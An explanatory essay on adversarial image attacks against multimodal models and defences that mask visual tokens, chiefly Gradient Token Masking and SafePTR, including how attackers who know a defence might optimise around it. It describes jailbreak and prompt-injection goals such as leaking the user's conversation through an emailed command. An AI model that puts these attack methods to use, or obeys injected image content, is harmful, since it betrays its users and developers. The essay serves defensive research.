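# Adaptive attacks on token-masking defences for multimodal models

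## How images become tokens and what it means to know the mask

Token masking is a defence for multimodal language models, which take pictures and text as input and answer in text. An attacker can change a picture's pixels too slightly for a person to notice and still make the model give an answer the attacker chose in advance. The model converts a picture into a few hundred vectors called visual tokens, and Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *Localize and Neutralize* that these attacks depend on a small number of them. A token-masking defence tries to identify those tokens and blank them before the model answers.

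Token masking can work well against an attacker who made the image without knowing about the defence. Whether it works against an attacker who does know is harder to answer, and the question itself needs careful wording because "knowing the mask" can mean several different things.

### From pixels to the first output token

*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the open model LLaVA-1.5. The model is old by now, but researchers still test many attacks and defences on it, and its design is simple enough to follow by hand. It has three parts: an image encoder called CLIP (a network trained to match pictures with captions), a small projector, and a language model called Vicuna.

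The software first makes the picture square and resizes it to 336 by 336 pixels. The encoder divides it into patches 14 pixels on a side. Since 336 / 14 = 24, that gives 24 rows of 24 patches, or 576 in all. For each patch the encoder produces a vector of 1,024 numbers, and the projector converts each of these into a vector as long as the ones the language model uses for words, which is 5,120 numbers in the version that *X-LLaVA* (2024) describes. These 576 converted vectors are the visual tokens. (In the original LLaVA, from *Visual Instruction Tuning* by Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), the projector was a single matrix. LLaVA-1.5 has a two-layer network there, and nothing below turns on the difference.)

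The user's text is converted in a similar way, into one vector per word or piece of a word. The language model takes the visual and text tokens as one row and updates every vector, layer after layer. It then computes a probability for each entry in its vocabulary from the hidden state, which is the vector at the last position in the last layer. The entry it picks is the first output token. The model adds this token to the end of the row and repeats the process to produce the next one.

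The number of tokens per image varies between models. InternVL3.5 divides a 448-pixel image into a 32 by 32 grid, then merges each two-by-two block, which leaves 256 tokens (*Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models*, 2026). LLaVA-NeXT encodes up to five views of a picture separately, producing at most 2,880 tokens (*Don't Ask the LLM*, 2026). The masking budget k, the number of tokens a defence removes, is therefore better expressed as a share of the total. Five per cent is about 29 tokens in LLaVA-1.5, 13 in InternVL3.5 and up to 144 in LLaVA-NeXT.

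A visual token corresponds only roughly to a small square of the picture, because every patch exchanges information with every other patch within the encoder. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, measured how much location still matters. They took 4,318 simple photographs, replaced some of the visual tokens with an average vector, and checked whether the model still recognised a particular object. When they replaced the tokens over the object and right next to it, about 33 per picture, LLaVA-1.5 stopped mentioning the object in 72% of its descriptions. Replacing only the tokens over the object itself, about 13 per picture, had this effect in 33% of descriptions. Replacing the "register" tokens, a handful with unusually large values that may store information about the whole picture, had it in just 5%.

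Information about an ordinary object therefore stays mostly in the tokens at the object's location, with some spreading to neighbouring tokens. However, the experiment did not test optimised noise. An attacker need not follow this pattern, and can in principle change pixels in one corner of the image to alter a token in another.

### The attack as an optimisation

Call the user's prompt x, the picture y, and the output that the attacker wants t₁, t₂, … tₙ. The model produces one token at a time, so the probability of the whole target is a product:

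P(t | x, y) = π(t₁ | x, y) · π(t₂ | x, t₁, y) · … · π(tₙ | x, t₁ … tₙ₋₁, y)

where π is the model's probability for the next token. The attacker looks for an altered picture y′ that solves

maximise P(t | x, y′), subject to |y′ᵢ − yᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

The number ε (epsilon) is the perturbation bound. Colour values usually run from 0 to 255, so a bound of 8/255 lets each value move by at most 8 steps. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*, used bounds of 4, 8 and 16. Zhang and colleagues went up to 64, a quarter of the range, and also tried no bound at all. The bound is artificial, and Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, acknowledge that it does not match real threats very well. They defend it because it is precise, and argue that a system which fails under it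 will almost certainly fail under realistic conditions too.

The standard way to search for y′ is projected gradient descent, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as the benchmark attack on image classifiers. Applied to a multimodal model it goes like this:

1. Start from the original picture, or from a random point within the bound.
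2. Run the model, then work backwards through it to find how the probability of the target would change if each pixel value went up a little. This list of slopes is the gradient.
3. Move every pixel value by a small fixed step in whichever direction raises the probability.
4. Pull any value that has left the allowed range back to its edge, and return to step 2.

Mądry and colleagues ran this from 100,000 random starting points per example on small classifiers of digits and objects. The runs ended at very similar levels of success, and they conjectured that no other method relying on gradients alone would do much better. Multimodal models seem harder to attack this way. When Wang and colleagues tried the plain version on LLaVA, they could not force exact outputs. They then switched to Adam, an optimiser that keeps running averages of past gradients, and replaced the clipping in step 4 with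 a smooth function whose output always stays within the allowed range. With these changes and the same objective, the attack succeeded in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the prompt.

Those percentages are attack success rates (ASR), the share of test cases in which the attack gets the output it aims for. Studies judge success differently. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o check each answer against a criterion. Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Image Hijacks*, required an exact match when the target was a fixed string, and hand-graded attempts to obtain harmful answers.

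An attack's success rate also has to be compared with the rate for the unaltered picture. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, Wang and colleagues recorded a 43% success rate on LLaVA with the picture unaltered and 99% with pixel changes bounded by 8/255. For Qwen2-VL, the rates were 2% and 98%. In that set-up, a defence that reduced LLaVA's rate to 43% would cancel the whole effect of the altered pixels, but 43% would be a poor result on Qwen2-VL because its baseline is 2%.

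### What the attacker wants and controls

Some attack images work for only one prompt, but a universal image has to work for prompts the attacker has never seen. To train one, the attacker takes a large set of prompts and maximises the sum of log P(t | x, y′) over all of them. Bailey and colleagues trained theirs on 52,000 everyday instructions and tested on 1,000 others. For a fixed target string, their best images reached 100% success, although they could not get a working image under the tightest bound.

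The bound can also apply to area, as in a patch attack, where the attacker may set the pixels inside one square to any values but can't change the rest. Bailey and colleagues considered an assistant that looks at screenshots, where the attacker controls only one picture on a web page. They trained patches for a known position and "moving" patches that have to work wherever they land. Limiting the area matters for masking because a change to the whole image touches all 576 image patches in LLaVA-1.5, while a square 84 pixels wide covers only 36 if it lines up with the grid and at most 49 if it doesn't. The encoder can still spread the square's influence beyond those patches.

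Jailbreaks and prompt injections differ in who the attacker is. In a jailbreak, the user wants the model to break its developer's rules. In a prompt injection, a third party usually plants the image and the user is the victim, whose assistant might leak the conversation or recommend a malicious site. Zhang and colleagues class jailbreaks as an extreme form of prompt injection, which is fine as a taxonomy, but the two attackers work under very different constraints. A jailbreaker writes the prompt and has nobody to hide the changes to the image from, so Bailey and colleagues regard the case with no bound on those changes as the most relevant one for jailbreaks. Someone who plants an image on a website doesn't know what the user will ask, and so needs a universal image that works across prompts, preferably one that looks innocent. Attackers can also write instructions in the picture as legible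 text, but the defences discussed here target altered pixels.

### Why choosing the top k tokens blocks the gradient

A typical token-masking defence gives every visual token a saliency score, which measures how strongly the token influences the model's output or internal state. It then deletes the k highest-scoring tokens or replaces them with zeros or an average vector, and the language model answers from the resulting input. Neo and colleagues preferred the average vector in their experiments because visual tokens tend to have much larger values than text tokens, so an average visual token keeps the input closer to what the language model normally receives. Zhang and colleagues' Gradient Token Masking is a defence of this type.

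In a static attack, the attacker builds the image against the undefended model and then tries it on the defended one. An adaptive attacker designs the attack with the defence in mind. The obvious way to do this is to add the masking step to the model and run projected gradient descent on the combination, although this is harder than one might expect.

Let eⱼ be a visual token and mⱼ its mask, which is 0 if the defence removes the token and 1 if it keeps it. The language model receives mⱼeⱼ. When a pixel value p changes, the product rule gives

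change in mⱼeⱼ = mⱼ · (∂eⱼ/∂p) + eⱼ · (∂mⱼ/∂p).

The last term causes the trouble. Suppose three tokens have scores 5.0, 4.9 and 1.0, and the defence removes the one with the highest score. If the attacker lowers the top score by 0.05, the mask doesn't change, but if the attacker lowers it by 0.11, the defence removes the second token instead. The slope of mⱼ is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jump. Standard software returns only the first term, as though the mask were fixed.

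With the mask frozen, the attacker can use the gradient to load the attack onto the surviving tokens, but not to change which tokens survive. Changing the pixels also changes the scores, and the defence may well then mask the tokens that now carry the attack, so an image that worked at one step can fail at the next. Zhang and colleagues note that the discrete selection in their own defence can obstruct the optimisation, so a naive end-to-end attack need not be the strongest.

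When a defence obstructs an attacker's search, the attack's failure is weak evidence of safety. Carlini and colleagues warn about "gradient masking" (unrelated to token masking), where a defence makes gradients useless, so attacks that rely on them fail even though the harmful images still exist. Attackers can search for them instead by replacing the hard token selection with a smooth approximation, or by using methods that need no gradients.

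### What "knowing the mask" can mean

An attacker's access to the system is separate from their knowledge of the defence. White-box access means having the model's weights, and therefore being able to compute gradients. Black-box access means submitting inputs and reading the answers, sometimes with probabilities. Without the weights, an attacker can build the image on a similar open model and hope that it transfers to the target, or refine it through many queries. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, tabulated 65 studies and found that 36 assumed black-box access, 16 white-box access and 4 an intermediate level, while 9 covered several levels.

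Carlini and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography and assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. They allow the defender to keep a small secret, provided it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. They also argue that robustness against a white-box attacker implies robustness against a black-box one, but that the reverse does not hold.

The weakest attacker knows nothing about the mask and can only mount a static attack, which requires the weights of the undefended model or a similar one, but no access to the defence. Carlini and colleagues call withstanding such an attacker the "absolute bare-minimum" and see no justification for studying this case alone.

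If the defence instead always blanks the same positions and the attacker knows which, every mⱼ is a constant, the troublesome term really is zero, and the gradient is exact. An attacker who has the weights can then run projected gradient descent as though LLaVA-1.5 had 547 visual tokens instead of 576. Keeping the positions secret would probably not help for long. An attacker could move a small object around the picture, ask the model each time whether it is there, and note where the model misses it. This needs only queries, though the results from Neo and colleagues suggest it would take longer if the blanked tokens were scattered, because neighbouring tokens also hold part of the object. A fixed set of positions therefore looks like a poor secret by the standard of Carlini and colleagues.

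Most of the defences in dispute use a published rule to recompute the mask for every image. The attacker knows exactly how the mask is computed but cannot determine it in advance, because it depends on an image the attacker is still changing. Each change to the pixels shifts the token scores and may change the mask. One response is a defence-in-the-loop attack, which runs the defence at every step of the optimisation and keeps only changes that work after masking. If the scores come from gradients inside the model, this attack requires access to the weights. An attacker who can only query the defended system sees the effect of the current mask in each answer, without learning which tokens it removed, but needs many queries.

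When the score depends on the prompt as well as the image, as it does in Gradient Token Masking, full knowledge of the defence helps a jailbreaker more than it helps a third party. A jailbreaker who has the weights also knows the prompt, and so can compute the exact mask for any candidate image. A third party with the same weights can only guess the mask, because they have to guess what the user will ask.

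Finally, the defence can draw the mask at random for each input. The attacker may know the probability of each mask but not which one was drawn. Carlini and colleagues allow a defence to keep fresh randomness secret as long as its distribution is public. An attacker who has the weights can sample many masks privately and look for an image that works under most of them. An attacker limited to queries can submit the same image repeatedly. If the image succeeds on one draw in five, ten independent attempts give an 89% chance of at least one success. This helps a jailbreaker, who can keep trying, much more than someone whose planted image will reach its victim only once.

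## The case for masking: Gradient Token Masking

Knowing the mask helps an attacker only if masking works. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) make the fullest argument that it does in *Localization then Neutralization*, the complete version of the paper that the machine-learning conference ICML lists as *Localize and Neutralize*. They ran an experiment which suggests that an attack image relies on few of its visual tokens, derived a score that takes little compute to find those tokens, and showed that removing the top-scoring 5% stops most of the static attacks they tried. Many of the results are very good, but the theorem meant to connect them to the experiment is less convincing, because one of its assumptions is nearly the same as its conclusion.

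### The sliding-window experiment

Zhang and colleagues started with a universal image made by the method of Bailey and colleagues, which they call ImgHijack. The image's target is a fixed string from Qwen2-VL, and its perturbation bound is 32. They converted the image into visual tokens, replaced a window of consecutive tokens with zeros, and recorded how often the attack still worked. They slid this window along the whole sequence and repeated the test with windows of different widths.

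At most positions the success rate barely moved, but at a few narrow intervals it fell sharply. They found the same pattern for an attack patch 100 pixels wide and for a jailbreak image with a bound of 64, both again on Qwen2-VL. From this they infer that the attack depends on a small set of critical tokens, and that masking this set is enough to stop it. That would make defence much easier, because a defender would have to blank much of the picture to remove an attack that drew equally on every part of it.

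The valleys are good evidence that the attack depends on something in those intervals. The plateaus are harder to interpret, because they show only that the attack survives losing those tokens while keeping all the rest. If an attack image carried the same signal in two distant places, blanking either one would leave the attack working, and both would look redundant even though the attack needs one of them. Zhang and colleagues make the stronger claim that the critical tokens could maintain the attack's "full performance" independently. Testing that directly would require keeping only the critical tokens and blanking everything else, which is the reverse of what a sliding window does.

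The window also moves along the token sequence, which normally runs through the image row by row, so a short window covers a horizontal strip. An attack packed into a small square would cross several rows and might show up as several shallow valleys, so the plots could understate how compact some attacks are.

Three images on one model are too few to establish a general principle, and at least one other attack appears less sparse. *Hidden Tail* (2025) describes images that make a model produce extremely long answers, and its attention maps show the model's attention spread across the whole of each image. Attention is only a rough guide to which tokens an attack needs, since a model can attend to tokens that the attack could do without. Still, it is unclear whether sparsity is a property of the models or of the way attackers have so far optimised their images.

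### From the full gradient to a cheaper score

Sliding a window across every image would be far too slow as a defence, and a defender doesn't know which output to test for. Zhang and colleagues therefore look for a score that ranks the tokens all at once.

Their ideal score starts from the attacker's own loss, L = −log P(t | x, y′), which falls as the target output becomes more likely. For each visual token eⱼ, they take the length of the gradient of L with respect to that token:

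‖∇L with respect to eⱼ‖

A large value means that a small change to the token would greatly change the probability of the attacker's output. The defence would then mask the k tokens with the largest values. Zhang and colleagues reject this version because working backwards through a whole output is slow. The defender would also have to let the model write its answer first, then treat that answer as the suspected target.

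A version that needs less compute takes the gradient of the probability of only the first output token, t₁, which requires one forward and one backward pass. It makes sense when the attack changes how the answer begins. If the model would normally start with "The" but the altered picture makes it start with "Download", the input tokens responsible for the switch should have large gradients.

A problem arises when the attacker's target begins with the same token as the model's natural answer. Zhang and colleagues call this token alignment and give the example of both answers starting with "I". The image then doesn't need to change the first token, so its influence appears only later.

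Write τ for the first token and z for the raw scores (logits) that the model turns into probabilities. The gradient of the first token's log-probability is

∇ log π(τ) = ∇z(τ) − Σ π(τ′) ∇z(τ′),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If the model is almost certain of τ, the sum is almost equal to ∇z(τ) and the two terms cancel. With only two candidate tokens, the formula reduces to (1 − π(τ)) times the difference between their gradients. Say that difference is 2. At a probability of 0.5 the result is 1, but at 0.999 it is 0.002.

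A small gradient can still be useful, because shrinking every token's value by the same factor leaves the ranking unchanged. But the gradient must retain information about the attack. The first-token gradient measures how the picture affects the choice of opening token, and an aligned attack doesn't need to change that choice. Zhang and colleagues prove a version of this. They assume that the model is nearly certain of its first token, that the target starts with that token, that the attack moves the visual tokens only slightly, and that the log-probability varies smoothly. Under these assumptions, the first-token gradient for the attacked picture equals the one for the clean picture, plus an error about as small as the change in the visual tokens.

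The assumption that changes are small applies to the image encoder's output vectors. A tight bound on pixel changes doesn't guarantee small changes in those vectors, because an attacker optimises the pixels to have a large effect. The assumption is even less plausible for a patch or an image with no such bound, and Zhang and colleagues test GTM on both.

Token alignment does occur in real attacks. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced UltraBreak, a jailbreak that adds an instruction to the prompt to open the reply with a set phrase and trains the image towards a target that opens with the same phrase. The text can therefore determine the first token while the image influences the rest. An attacker could also do this with VMA, a method from Wang and colleagues that can target one segment of the output and leave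 the opening alone.

GTM avoids the first token's probability altogether. It uses h₁, the hidden state from which the model predicts the first token. This vector has thousands of components, so it can change considerably while the most likely token stays the same. The score for visual token eⱼ is

sⱼ = ‖∇‖h₁‖ with respect to eⱼ‖.

The inner bars give the length of the hidden state h₁, and the outer bars give the size of that length's gradient. The score therefore measures how strongly a small change to one visual token can change the length of h₁. The defender can compute it without a target output.

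### A worked example

Suppose each visual token is a single number and h₁ has two components, 3 and 4, so its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5. Raising a token slightly moves h₁ in some direction, and the GTM score is the absolute value of the dot product between h₁ and that direction, divided by 5.

Token A moves h₁ by (1, 0) for each unit of change, so its score is 3/5 = 0.6. Token B moves it by (1, 2) and scores (3 + 8)/5 = 2.2. Token C moves it by (4, −3) and scores (12 − 12)/5 = 0. With a budget of one token, GTM masks B. Token C has the largest effect on the hidden state, but it moves h₁ at a right angle to its current direction, and a tiny movement that way doesn't alter the length.

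Whether B is the right token to remove depends on how the visual tokens affect the attacker's loss on the later output tokens. Let g be the direction of change in h₁ that raises this loss most steeply. The true importance of each visual token is then the absolute value of the dot product between g and the direction in which that token moves h₁.

| Token | Movement of h₁ | GTM score | Importance if g = (0.6, 0.8) | Importance if g = (0.8, −0.6) |
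|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| B | (1, 2) | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| C | (4, −3) | 0 | 0 | 5.0 |

When g is (0.6, 0.8), it points the same way as h₁ and the scores are exactly right. When g is (0.8, −0.6), it is perpendicular to h₁. Token C now carries the attack, but GTM removes B, the token that matters least.

### The ranking theorem

Zhang and colleagues' main theorem states that, for an aligned attack, there is a positive number C, the same for every visual token, such that

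‖∇L with respect to eⱼ‖ = C · sⱼ + a small error.

If this holds, ranking the tokens by GTM's cheap score gives the same order as ranking them by the full loss, apart from near-ties. The argument has four steps:

1. Split the loss into a part for the first output token and a part for all later ones. Under token alignment, the first part has roughly the gradient it would have on a clean picture. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a background that barely differs between visual tokens.
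2. Treat the probability of every later token as a function of h₁. By the chain rule, the later part of the gradient is then g multiplied by the effect of eⱼ on h₁.
3. Write the GTM score in the same form. It is h₁, divided by its own length, multiplied by the effect of eⱼ on h₁.
4. Assume that g ≈ λh₁ for some positive number λ. The expressions in steps 2 and 3 now differ only by a constant factor, C = λ‖h₁‖.

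The proof also assumes that the attack succeeds, meaning that the target is far more likely with the altered picture than with the clean one, and that the model behaves almost linearly near the altered picture. These assumptions are ordinary for this kind of argument. Step 4 makes the much stronger assumption that the gradient driving all the later tokens points along the hidden state. The right-hand column of the table shows what can happen when it doesn't.

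Zhang and colleagues make this assumption without arguing for it. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so g and h₁ are unlikely to line up without some specific reason. Anyone with the weights and a set of successful attack images could measure the angle between g and h₁, which would be the most useful single check on the theory.

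Step 2 is also doubtful. A standard decoder uses h₁ only to predict the first output token. When it predicts later tokens, it reads from the image tokens directly and from vectors that the earlier layers computed. At best, h₁ is a good summary of information that reaches the later tokens by other routes. The focus on length is also odd, since language models like the one in LLaVA-1.5 rescale the last vector to a standard size before predicting from it. Lengthening the vector before this rescaling, without changing its direction, has practically no effect on the next token.

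Even if the ranking were correct, the theorem would not prove that masking the top tokens stops an attack. It only links one saliency score to another. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, whereas GTM replaces a whole token with zeros, and the token with the steepest gradient may not be the one whose removal matters most. Zhang and colleagues call the theorem a "theoretical guarantee for accurate localization", but it is safer to read it as a motivation for the score. The score may still work well when the theorem's assumptions fail, and the case for GTM rests mainly on its experimental results.

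### The algorithm

For each picture and prompt, GTM does the following:

1. Convert the picture into visual tokens.
2. Run the model on the picture and prompt as far as h₁.
3. Work backwards from the length of h₁ to get a score for every visual token.
4. Replace the k highest-scoring tokens with zeros or with an average vector.
5. Generate the answer from the remaining visual tokens and the full prompt.

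Zhang and colleagues set k at 5% of the visual tokens. When they varied the share, masking more than 5% reduced attack success only slightly further and did more damage to ordinary answers.

The method needs no retraining and no second model, but running it requires access to the model's weights to compute gradients. It adds little time or memory. Average running time rose from 3.28 to 3.50 seconds, or about 7%, and GPU memory use rose from 15.66 to 16.96 GiB. In the same comparison, DiffPure, a defence that cleans the picture with a separate image-generating model, took 7.22 seconds, and Guard, which detects jailbreaks from the model's outputs, took 25.35 seconds.

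### Results against static attacks

The main tests cover two families of prompt injection and several kinds of jailbreak. The VMA attacks have five goals: forcing an exact output, extracting private information, inserting a watermark, hijacking the answer and making the model refuse to help. The ImgHijack attacks have two: forcing a fixed string and "leak-context", which makes the model write a command that emails the user's words to the attacker. For jailbreaks, Zhang and colleagues trained universal images on part of AdvBench and part of HarmBench, a similar set, and tested them on the rest. They also tried two stronger optimisers: APGD, which adjusts its step size, and MI-FGSM, which carries momentum from one step to the next.

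| Attack | Success without defence | Success with GTM |
|---|---|---|
| VMA on Qwen2-VL, average of five goals | 90.54% | 0.00% |
| VMA on Phi-3-Vision, average of five goals | 99.09% | 1.64% |
| VMA on LLaVA-1.5, average of five goals | 99.64% | 1.27% |
| ImgHijack, fixed string, bounds from 16 to none | 100% | 0.00–5.45% |
| ImgHijack, leak-context, bounds from 16 to none | 67.27–100% | 0.00% |
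| ImgHijack, patch in a known position, both goals | 97.27–100% | 0.00% |
| ImgHijack, moving 320-pixel patch, fixed string | 48.18% | 13.64% |
| Universal jailbreak images, bounds from 16 to none | 68.18–97.27% | 0.00–0.91% |
| APGD jailbreak, bounds of 16 and 32 | 80% and 97% | 1% and 6% |
| MI-FGSM jailbreak, bounds of 16 and 32 | 96% and 95% | 4% and 5% |
| BAP, image and text | 30.91% | 20.91% |
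| UMK, image and text | 98.18% | 24.55% |
| JPS, image and text | 99.09% | 10.00% |

Most of these reductions are far too large to be due to chance. Apart from the APGD and MI-FGSM rows, the individual results behind the table are all multiples of 1/110, which suggests about 110 test cases each. An exact zero in 110 independent cases is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%.

The VMA results are also consistent across three quite different models. The highest attack success rate is 6.36%, for hijacking on Phi-3-Vision. A low success rate shows only that the attacker's output rarely appeared, but in the sample answers Zhang and colleagues print, the model usually also returns to the user's question. When asked whether there was food on a table, Phi-3-Vision under attack described a teddy bear on a subway seat. With GTM, it answered that no food was visible.

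DiffPure protected slightly better than GTM, with a 0% attack success rate in every VMA and ImgHijack test, so GTM's advantages over DiffPure are its speed and the quality of its ordinary answers. Against the universal jailbreak images, GTM protected about as well as Guard in about a seventh of the running time. Attack success rates under Guard ranged from 0.91% to 1.82%.

The APGD and MI-FGSM results show that images from stronger optimisers are still fragile when someone removes a few tokens afterwards. Zhang and colleagues conclude from these results that GTM disrupts the attacker's gradient optimisation, but the tests can't show this because the attacks are static, so the optimiser had finished before GTM was applied to the image. Zhang and colleagues' own adaptive attacks, which take GTM into account, succeed considerably more often.

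### Where masking works less well

Moving patches are the weakest point among the ImgHijack attacks. With the 320-pixel patch and a fixed target string, more than a quarter of the attacks that had worked still worked under GTM. The 400-pixel patch shows a similar proportion, but it succeeded in only 9.09% of cases to begin with, and in 2.73% under GTM. On the leak-context goal GTM did much better, cutting the larger patch's success from 41.82% to 1.82%. (The smaller patch never achieved that goal, even without a defence.)

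Bailey and colleagues noticed that patches trained to work anywhere develop readable, high-level features. The model may process these more like ordinary picture content, which could spread their influence over more tokens and explain why moving patches are harder for GTM to stop. But UltraBreak counts against this as a complete explanation. Cui and colleagues train their image under random shifts, rotations and changes of size, and penalise fine-grained noise, so that it forms robust patterns such as letters and shapes. GTM still cuts UltraBreak's success rate from 71.54% to 7.88%.

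BAP, UMK and JPS alter the prompt as well as the picture. UMK, for instance, optimises the image together with a string of text added to the user's request. GTM doesn't change the text, so it leaves any effect the wording has on its own. That probably explains part of the weaker results, and running the same prompts with a blank picture would show how much. On BAP, GTM's modest reduction was still the best of the five defences that Zhang and colleagues compared. On UMK, CIDER, which checks the image and text against each other, and ECSO, which acts on the model's output, did better than GTM, reaching 0% and 10% respectively.

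The results for token alignment matter most for the theory, because the hidden-state score was designed to solve this problem. In a controlled test, Zhang and colleagues compared it with the first-token score, masking tokens in the same way each time. When the attack changed the first token, its success rate was 0.91% with either score. When the attack kept the natural first token, its success rate was 30.91% with the first-token score and 24.55% with GTM's score. If this test also used 110 cases, GTM's advantage is seven cases. About a quarter of the aligned attacks still succeeded against GTM, even though the attacker had not tried to evade the defence.

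A larger comparison on Qwen2-VL used the full AdvBench set with UltraBreak and JPS:

| Attack | Without defence | First-token score | GTM's hidden-state score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraBreak | 71.54% | 13.08% | 7.88% |
| JPS | 97.69% | 31.54% | 20.19% |

These percentages are consistent with a set of 520 requests, so GTM stopped about 27 more UltraBreak attacks and 59 more JPS attacks than the first-token score did. Gaps that large are unlikely to be due to chance, so the hidden-state score seems to be an improvement. JPS succeeded twice as often under GTM here as in the smaller test, where its success rate was 10%.

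However, the first-token score does better than the theory suggests. On UltraBreak it removes 58 percentage points of attack success, against 64 for GTM. If alignment left the first-token gradient with almost no information about the attack, the difference would probably be much bigger. Perhaps the model isn't nearly certain of its first token in these attacks, so the proof's assumptions don't apply. Or perhaps static attack images are so fragile that removing 5% of the tokens often breaks them even when the ranking is poor. Masking the same number of tokens at random would help separate these explanations, but both comparisons include only the two gradient scores.

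### What masking costs ordinary users

In their summary for lay readers, Zhang and colleagues write that GTM cut attack success to nearly zero "while preserving the model's usefulness". In the paper's main text, they report "virtually no performance degradation" on MM-Vet, a benchmark of open-ended questions about pictures that tests skills such as reading text, spatial reasoning and arithmetic. But in the appendix, GTM lowers the MM-Vet score from 62.3 to 56.8, and accuracy on HR-Bench-4K, which asks about high-resolution images, from 67.62% to 61.75%.

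Each drop is nearly 9% of the original score. Some operators would accept that in exchange for protection, but it isn't close to zero.

GTM compares well with DiffPure, which tends to garble small text. One MM-Vet question asks for the combined price of two bottles of wine on a list. The model gives the correct answer, $249.98, both without a defence and with GTM, but answers $233.98 after DiffPure has cleaned the image. Examples like this support the claim that GTM does less damage than DiffPure, which is weaker than the claim that GTM does almost no damage.

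GTM seems bound to lose some accuracy on harmless pictures, because it removes 5% of the visual tokens from every picture without checking whether it contains an attack. It picks the tokens with the most influence on the hidden state, and in a harmless picture those may well be the ones needed to answer the question. Neo and colleagues could sometimes stop LLaVA-1.5 from identifying an object by replacing fewer than half as many tokens as GTM would mask. A price tag or a distant sign in a large photograph may occupy only a handful of tokens.

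An operator could limit the damage by masking only the pictures that look suspicious. *GradMask* (Moon, Joty and Chi, 2022) used gradient-guided token masking to detect adversarial text inputs, which took roughly one forward and one backward pass. A similar detector for pictures would leave most ordinary users' pictures unmasked, though an attacker could then try to evade the detector and avoid masking altogether.

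## Other defences that remove or weaken tokens

GTM masks the visual tokens that most influence the model's hidden state. Other defences choose tokens by different rules. SafePTR prunes the tokens that differ most from a safety instruction, and DTR weakens tokens that make the model less likely to refuse. AMIA blacks out the image regions least related to the user's text, and OOD-VTP drops tokens that receive little attention from the text. Token Highlighter does something similar for text-only prompts.

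All five defences reduce the success of at least some static attacks. There is much less evidence on how well they work against attackers who know the defence. DTR's inventors have tested it against such attackers, first through a rough proxy and later with newly optimised images. The main papers on SafePTR, AMIA and OOD-VTP report no such test.

Most of the tests use jailbreaks from fixed collections. FigStep contains 500 pictures of harmful requests written as text. MM-SafetyBench has 5,040 pairs of pictures and prompts, with the harmful part shown as a generated picture, as text in the picture, or both. *Visual Token Compression Enhances Robustness of MLLMs* (Gu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), which introduced OOD-VTP, describes HADES as 750 pairs that combine written text, a generated picture and an appended image with optimised noise. The people who assembled these collections did not have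 the defences in mind, so results on the original images only measure performance against static attacks.

### SafePTR: pruning tokens for two layers

Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *SafePTR*, first looked for the layers where a jailbreak takes effect. They removed the hidden states of whichever input carried the attack, image or text, from a few consecutive layers and checked whether the attack still worked. Doing this in two to four early-middle layers cut the success rate from 67.3% to 4.2%, but it helped much less in later layers. The sensitive layers were 7 and 8 in LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, and 4 and 5 in DeepSeek-VL2.

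This experiment removed a whole input at a time, so it locates layers and can't tell us which tokens matter. For that, Chen and colleagues used a distance:

distance = 1 − cos(token's hidden state, safety instruction's hidden state)

The distance is 0 if the two vectors point the same way and 1 if they are perpendicular. Chen and colleagues call a token harmful when its distance exceeds a threshold. In LLaVA-1.5, harmful tokens made up 0.62% of the input tokens on MM-SafetyBench and 0.56% on FigStep, or about four tokens per input. The shares were 0.93% and 0.81% in MiniGPT-4, and 1.66% and 1.25% in DeepSeek-VL2, so the abstract's "less than 1%" doesn't hold for DeepSeek-VL2.

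The percentages also depend on the threshold. A token counts as harmful here if it lies far from the instruction, whether or not the attack depends on it. In one example, the flagged tokens covered armed figures and smoke, but also some plain background. Flagged tokens may overlap with the attack's critical tokens, but distance alone can't establish that.

The defence works like this:

1. Put a sentence in the input that asks the model to answer safely and to apologise if the content is harmful.
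2. At the first sensitive layer, compute the distance from this sentence to every visual token and, separately, to every token of the user's text.
3. Prune the most distant 10% of each group for two layers.
4. In parallel, run the same two layers without pruning.
5. Put the pruned tokens back, using their hidden states from the parallel run.

The last step is unusual because it restores the suspect tokens with all their information. Chen and colleagues argue that later layers contribute little to jailbreaks and need these tokens to interpret the image. Their results support the second claim. On LLaVA-1.5, pruning without restoration lowered the MM-Vet score from 30.3 to 24.5, and restoration raised it to 32.3.

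Chen and colleagues also varied the share of tokens they pruned on LLaVA-1.5. MME, in the last column, is a benchmark of questions about what a picture shows.

| Share pruned | FigStep attack success | MM-SafetyBench attack success | MM-Vet | MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 51.0% | 52.3% | 30.3 | 1,504 |
| 2.5% | 39.4% | 43.6% | 32.1 | 1,511 |
| 5% | 4.2% | 3.3% | 31.8 | 1,524 |
| 10% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 32.3 | 1,538 |
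| 40% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 31.1 | 1,402 |
| 80% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 23.6 | 1,318 |

Roughly four in five of the successful attacks still worked after 2.5% of tokens were pruned. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that about 0.6% of tokens cause the jailbreak, because pruning 2.5% should then stop nearly every attack if the distance correctly identifies those tokens. Most of the protection appears as pruning increases from 2.5% to 5%, or from 14 to 29 visual tokens. Perhaps some inputs have many more harmful tokens than average, or perhaps the attack fails only once the model has also lost a good deal of other information.

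The safety sentence might make the model more cautious even without pruning, as safety prompts often do. But if the sentence was also present in the 2.5% row, it can account for only a small part of the total effect.

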